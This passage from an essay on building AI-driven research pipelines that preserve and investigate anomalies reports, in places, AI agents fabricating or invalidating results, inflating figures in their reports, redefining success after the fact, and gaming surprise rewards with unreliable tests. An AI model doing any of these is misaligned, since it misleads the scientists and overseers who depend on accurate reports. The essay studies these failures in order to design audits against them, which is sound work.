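The pipeline should store the instrument's raw output. Whenever it drops, repairs or repeats something, it should log the record, the rule, the value that triggered the rule and the location of the raw copy. Astronomers could find more bursts in the Parkes recordings, and NASA could map the ozone hole, only because the original data still existed.

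The log has to be easy to search as well as complete. *DiscoveryAgent* tested whether an auditing model could find the false claims among 50 taken from its system's account of a project, 25 of which had been changed to make the results look better. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its accusations that were right (1 is perfect), was 0.965 with the project's records and 0.268 with only the report. Auditors did worse with the records of two other systems, although those records often contained the evidence. In one case, a report gave coverage as 58.7 per cent instead of 44.3, and three of six auditors missed the error because the summary only pointed to another file.

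An agent's report is a poor substitute for such records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 per cent of the cases researchers inspected.

The main cost is storage. Norris (2016), in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, expected the Australian radio telescope ASKAP to produce about 70 petabytes (70 million gigabytes) of calibrated data a year and reduce them to 4 petabytes of images. Keeping everything was too expensive, although Norris warned that the discarded data might have led to an unexpected discovery. A laboratory that can't afford to store everything can keep a random sample of its rejects. If it keeps one in 1,000, the sample will contain about ten examples of a kind of event that occurred 10,000 times, but it will almost certainly miss an event that occurred once.

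Rejection rules should test for an anomaly's cause, not just its size. A strong radio burst can look like interference, so Norris recommends checking whether the signal reached the telescope's separate antennas in the pattern expected from a distant source, instead of discarding every signal above a certain strength.

An unexplained change in the share of excluded data is a warning sign. Someone should also pick ten exclusions at random each month and try to recover the original data.

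### 2. Write down a prediction before each run

According to *Agon*, agents miss anomalies because they have no model of what a normal result looks like. The paper also describes its system redefining success after the fact, which is much easier to spot if the agent has written down a prediction beforehand.

The best-developed version is the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol of July 2026, which Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability, a reason and an observation that would test it. After a test, it adds the result and a new probability. The software blocks marking a hypothesis as supported if its probability is below 0.8, or as refuted if its probability is above 0.2. Nobody can overwrite an earlier entry.

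Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one project, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on the metal atoms' electrons, and the tests reduced it to 0.14. A refined version of the explanation fell from 0.58 to 0.18. The agent then turned to a different explanation, which became part of its final rule.

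An agent with a planning scaffold and the same language model spent 83 per cent of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This comparison is biased towards the protocol, because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, and each effective use of that tool automatically counted as an update. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not test whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

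Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them. There is some evidence for this, since hypotheses that merged earlier, tested ones started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for new ideas. But the agent may also have tested these hypotheses too gently, and it judged its own evidence. The results therefore don't show that the protocol can register the most important kind of surprise, in which a strong belief turns out to be wrong. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor. A builder could also require a second agent to design the hardest test it can for any hypothesis above 0.7.

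For single measurements, the agent can give a range that it expects to contain the result 90 per cent of the time. This adds only a few lines of text per run and makes the agent's calibration easy to check. Over 100 independent runs, about ten results should fall outside their ranges. If none do, the ranges are almost certainly too wide to expose an anomaly, since this would happen with accurate ranges only about three times in 100,000. If 30 do, the agent is overconfident or something is wrong with the equipment.

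### 3. Run a detector that ignores the goal

A separate detector can search the data for anything unusual, whether or not it relates to the project's goal, so it can catch surprises that the agent's written predictions don't cover.

The CMS experiment at CERN has run such detectors under severe limits. Its first filter, called a trigger, cuts 40 million collision events a second to 100,000 and must accept or reject each one within 3.8 microseconds, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Most triggers look for patterns that physicists have chosen in advance, and nobody can recover a rejected event. CMS has therefore added two programs, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that keep unusual events of any kind, as Vami (2026) explains in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*.

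Both rely on a network that compresses an event into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. The network trains on a random sample of collisions, so it rebuilds common kinds of event well and unusual kinds badly. Since 2025, according to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026), AXOL1TL's score has been

score = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where xᵢ is a measured value and xᵢ′ is the rebuilt one. In 2024 the two programs saved more than four billion events. Those that no other trigger had selected took up less than 1 per cent of the first filter's output.

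These triggers have not yet led to a discovery, and Vami describes searching their events for new physics as the next step. In a separate search of older data, five anomaly-detection methods found nothing that reached three standard deviations, and a discovery requires five. The methods do work on known cases. When physicists withheld all labels, one kind of method picked out the top quark from ordinary data, and they then used the method's scores to work out the particle's mass and how it decays.

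CMS also added simulated signals to test how much sensitivity a search loses by being general. The anomaly detectors found the signals more easily than a search with no detector, but less easily than a search designed for that signal. A filter designed for particles that decay into two parts did worse than no filter when the particle decayed into three. That is a good reason to run a general detector beside the main search, because tuning the main search for one kind of signal can make it worse at finding others.

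Anomaly detectors have biases too. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that both programs tend to give higher scores to events with more particles, so they could miss an unusual event with few particles. Using both helps a little. According to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (2026), CICADA is better at finding many faint, scattered signals, and AXOL1TL is better at finding clearly grouped ones. Detectors can also flag events only because they are rare. In the search of older data, one method would have done this with high-mass events, so physicists set its threshold separately for each mass.

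Norris planned a similar detector for ASKAP's planned survey, the Evolutionary Map of the Universe. Astronomers expected the survey to find about 70 million radio sources, when they knew of only 2.5 million. The plan was to look for groups of objects that match no known type, and to compare the whole survey with a simulated sky that includes the telescope's limitations. This second kind of check, which NASA's ozone threshold lacked, was meant to find trends that no single object would reveal.

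The survey's founding paper, *EMU* (2011), predicted that most outliers would be bad data, but that these would help find faults in the telescope. In *Discovery of Odd Radio Circles and Other Peculiars*, Gupta, Norris and colleagues (2025) used object detection to find real oddities in the survey. Object detection software is normally trained on labelled examples, so this is better evidence that software can find more examples of a known oddity than that it can notice the first one.

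An anomaly detector is failing if the main pipeline already keeps everything the detector flags, or if the flagged items share some uninteresting property such as brightness. The CMS anomaly triggers avoid the first problem because they mostly select events that the ordinary triggers do not.

### 4. Search for surprises

Besides detecting odd data when it arrives, a pipeline can choose experiments because their results might be surprising. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this with existing datasets. It is given data and a budget but no research question. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) measures surprise by how far a result shifts a language model's belief.

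The system asks the model n times whether a hypothesis is true, writes and runs code to test it, and then asks n times again with the result in view. If the model says yes k₁ times before and k₂ times after, its beliefs are

before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as answers accumulate. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two curves, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

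surprise = ∫ after(θ) ln [after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

where θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief also crosses 0.5. With n = 10, two hypotheses might give:

| Yes before | Yes after | Average belief | Divergence | Counts as surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75, then 0.45 | 2.43 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.92, then 0.77 | 1.30 | No |

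The second curve includes the earlier answers, so a hypothesis that the model accepted ten times out of ten counts as a surprise only if the model then rejects it ten times out of ten. This makes the measure strictest where the model was most confident, which is where a surprise could be most valuable.

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one grows out of earlier results. To choose which branch to extend, it gives each a score:

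score = s/N + C √(2 ln M / N)

Here s is the number of surprises found in the branch, N is the number of visits to it, M is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how much the system explores. With C = 1 and 44 visits to the parent, a branch with 12 surprises in 40 visits scores 0.73, and a new branch with one surprise in four visits scores 1.63. The system extends the new branch, even though a slightly smaller share of its visits found surprises.

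Across 21 datasets, this search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods given the same 500 tests. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects to judge hypotheses from four of the datasets. About 67 per cent of AutoDiscovery's surprises also surprised these raters, compared with 11 per cent when the search instead followed the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising. The raters found the results of both searches about equally interesting. They were recruited online and spent about a minute on each hypothesis, so their ratings are weak evidence of what would surprise a specialist.

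Testing 500 hypotheses at an average of 75 seconds each takes about ten hours. A plain program that tried up to a million subsets of the data finished in under ten minutes and produced 109 distinct surprises on average, though its analyses were often shallow. It makes sense to run the faster program first.

#### When surprise misleads

A result may surprise a language model only because the model lacks relevant knowledge. About a third of AutoDiscovery's surprises did not surprise the raters, possibly for this reason. The model can also fail to take its own recent findings into account. When Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues gave the model its relevant earlier findings before asking for its first belief, the number of surprises fell by about 37 per cent (*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

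Rewarding the system only for the remaining surprises did not change how many it found. Changing how it chose the next hypothesis raised the number by 31 per cent on average. The system skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had already led the model to reassess, and preferred those least like anything it had tested.

Rewarding an agent for surprising results also encourages it to run unreliable tests. Suppose a test on ten rows of data contradicts a true belief 30 per cent of the time, and a test on 1,000 rows does so 1 per cent of the time. An agent rewarded for each surprise gets 30 times as much reward from these errors by running the smaller test. The pipeline should therefore reward a surprise only after it has held up in a larger sample that the agent did not choose.

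Students at the University of Washington found that AutoDiscovery's results depended heavily on the data they gave it. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) reports that one group gave it 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor designs. About half its hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. On real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads. Another group learned that the tests used to check a battery's health might speed up its ageing. The evidence was a correlation, so only a controlled experiment can show whether they do.

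#### Scoring novelty instead

SciLink, the microscopy system in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, compares results with published papers instead of with a model's beliefs. It turns every observation into a claim, including observations unrelated to the original question. Another agent searches the literature, and a third scores the claim from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a challenge to established theory). In three demonstrations, the claims scored 2, 3 and 2. The first was about lines of missing sulphur atoms in a thin crystal, a defect that other researchers had already described.

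The literature search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but novelty is a poor guide to what deserves follow-up. OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos would have scored 5 for novelty, though the result came from a loose cable. Fleming's plate might have scored 1 or 2, since bacteriologists already knew that one microbe can inhibit another. SciLink's developers acknowledge that the system sometimes overinterprets data, that its literature agent cannot read figures, and that they have not tested it on a large body of unpublished results.

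A builder should use surprise and novelty scores to order the queue and never to delete anything from it. If most of the top items are textbook facts or noise, the scores need fixing.

### 5. Give follow-up its own budget and its own agent

An agent trying to raise a score has little reason to investigate a result that won't raise it. The two machine-learning agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied finished with more than half their model credit unspent, so a larger general budget would not have helped. The pipeline has to reserve part of its budget for anomalies, and someone other than the main agent has to spend it.

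The evidence for this step is indirect. CMS reserves some of its trigger capacity for unusual events, but it does not have to follow up each one with a month of laboratory work. How much capacity a pipeline should reserve depends on the cost of checks. In the earlier example of 200 flags from 10,000 runs, repeating every flag and studying the survivors cost about 1,350 units, which adds about 13.5 per cent to the cost of the runs if each run costs one unit.

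The builder should reward the follow-up agent for establishing the cause of an anomaly, whether it is a new effect or a dirty lens. An agent rewarded for discoveries will have an incentive to oversell artefacts, while one rewarded for closing cases may blame everything on contamination. The builder can score the agent accurately by mixing in cases with known causes.

The agent should receive the raw record, the prediction and the conditions of the run, but not the main agent's explanation. In *InquiTree*, models could be worse at spotting false results midway through a long project than when they saw the same results in isolation. The builder can also start several agents from different suspected causes. Anthropic's researchers similarly gave agents different research directions to stop them from converging.

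This step is failing if money is left over while flags remain unexamined. It is also failing if nearly every case ends with the same verdict and the agent ran no test that could have contradicted it.

### 6. Bring in experts at set points

In the DiscoveryAgent system, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the hypothesis between rounds of research, and the agents work without the scientist within each round. Its developers compared a steered run with an autonomous one on predicting how mutations change a protein's function. They scored how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 being a perfect match. The median score was 0.551 for the steered run and 0.531 for the autonomous run.

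The steered model did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements, which is more than expected by chance. But the comparison used only one run of each kind and one scientist, so it doesn't show that another scientist would have helped as much. It also measured progress towards a fixed score, not whether anomalies were kept.

In a more relevant project from *DiscoveryAgent*, on galaxy distances, an astronomer and the agents noticed that a small network using only five brightness and colour measurements beat early networks that also used images of the galaxies. They investigated this for several rounds, then built a network that combined the two kinds of data in a new way. On a separate sample, the new network scored 0.971 at separating nearby galaxies from distant ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.954 for images alone and 0.900 for the five measurements alone. No one ran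 a matching project with the agents alone, so we don't know whether they would have followed up the surprise by themselves.

Steering takes time. The astronomer took part in 16 rounds, and an economist in another project had to keep correcting agents that treated correlations as causes.

Reviewers also need help with the records. The developers put errors into a paper about the agents' work and gave eight people an hour to find them. The groups were tiny, but their results differed widely. The four people who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while the four who also had the full records and an auditing agent found an average of 3.5.

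A pipeline can still flag surprises faster than experts can review them. In the AutoDiscovery follow-up, about 85 of every 200 hypotheses initially counted as surprising. At ten minutes each, one person would need 14 hours to review them, while the system could test all 200 in about four hours. Taking earlier findings into account cuts the list to about 53, which would still take about nine hours to review.

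A fixed quota of anomalies for expert review is safer than an open queue. Each week an expert might see the ten highest-ranked anomalies, plus five chosen at random from the rest to show what the ranking misses. If the expert starts approving items in seconds, or overlooks test cases that the builder planted, the quota is too large.

### Can a scaffold make this much difference?

All six additions change the scaffold, meaning the software and rules around a model, but Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5 per cent of the variation in agents' success. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree that the model matters more. With their protocol, GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, while the older GPT-4.1 produced only four. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

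Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, found that in about a quarter of an ordinary agent's failures, the agent identified evidence that conflicted with a hypothesis but did not revise the hypothesis. They built EpiCompass, a scaffold that labels whether each observation supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each hypothesis. It lists unresolved conflicts as directions to explore and makes the agent review the whole record before giving a final answer.

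Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass with three models on tasks where an agent must discover a hidden law, such as an altered version of gravity. EpiCompass beat three other scaffolds on the main measure in every combination of model and benchmark. Its accuracy was up to 21 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. All the scaffolds had the same limit on experiments, but EpiCompass encourages the agent to investigate further before it submits an answer, and it makes extra calls to the model. Either may account for some of the gain. The tasks also have a definite right answer and no equipment faults that could produce false anomalies.

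The two findings are compatible, because neither of the scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared required the agent to record conflicts. Some of the additions depend very little on how well the model reasons. A rule that keeps the raw data will preserve a strange plate even if the agent classes it as worthless, and a separate detector can flag it, though recognising what the plate means depends much more on the model.

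### An acceptance test

Before relying on a pipeline, a builder can plant anomalies in it, which should include both real effects and artefacts, and count how many pass each of the four steps. In a laboratory that grows bacteria, for example, somebody could put an antibiotic-producing strain in one well and an air bubble in another. The test also needs runs with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

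The tester must add the anomalies at the start, to the sample or the raw data, because a test that adds them after cleaning cannot reveal what the cleaning step deletes. The tester should be somebody who did not build the pipeline, and should remove clues such as file names. Real effects are harder to plant than artefacts because a language model may have read about them. Unpublished effects from the laboratory's own work are best. Otherwise, the tester can replace familiar names with codes, as Zhang and Li did with genes.

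With 40 anomalies of each kind, the results might look like this:

| Step | Real effects | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 36 | 38 |
| Noticed | 27 | 30 |
| Followed up | 9 | 12 |
| Reported with the right cause | 8 | 10 |

This hypothetical pipeline keeps only 20 per cent of the real effects, and most of the losses occur between detection and follow-up. A perfect detector would raise the final count from 8 to about 11, while following up three quarters of the effects already detected would raise it to 18. A builder who saw only the final count might spend money on improving detection instead of follow-up.

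An artefact passes the last step if the pipeline traces it and reports it as an artefact. The tester should separately count any artefact that the pipeline reports as a discovery. An agent that keeps the textbook answer but clearly reports the conflicting data should get credit for noticing and reporting, even if it has not found the cause.

Small tests can make a pipeline look more reliable than it is. If a pipeline catches all 40 real effects in a test, its true miss rate for effects of that kind could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The builder should also give human scientists the same cases and the same number of hours, as a baseline.

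Astronomers have found such tests hard to run. *WTF?* (Crawford, Norris and Polsterer, 2016) describes a plan to hide simulated discoveries in survey data and invite other groups to find them by any method. Norris reported that this was less successful than expected. Outsiders struggled with the file formats and the project needed dedicated staff, but the biggest problem was that finding the unexpected was harder than the organisers had thought.

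A builder can tune a pipeline to pass the test, just as physicists can tune a filter to one kind of decay. To guard against this, the tester should keep at least one kind of anomaly secret during development and report the pipeline's results on it separately. Those results are the closest available guide to how the pipeline will treat an anomaly nobody has imagined, but they are imperfect because the tester had to imagine the secret kind. The tester should repeat the test with new cases whenever the model, the cleaning rules or the detector changes.
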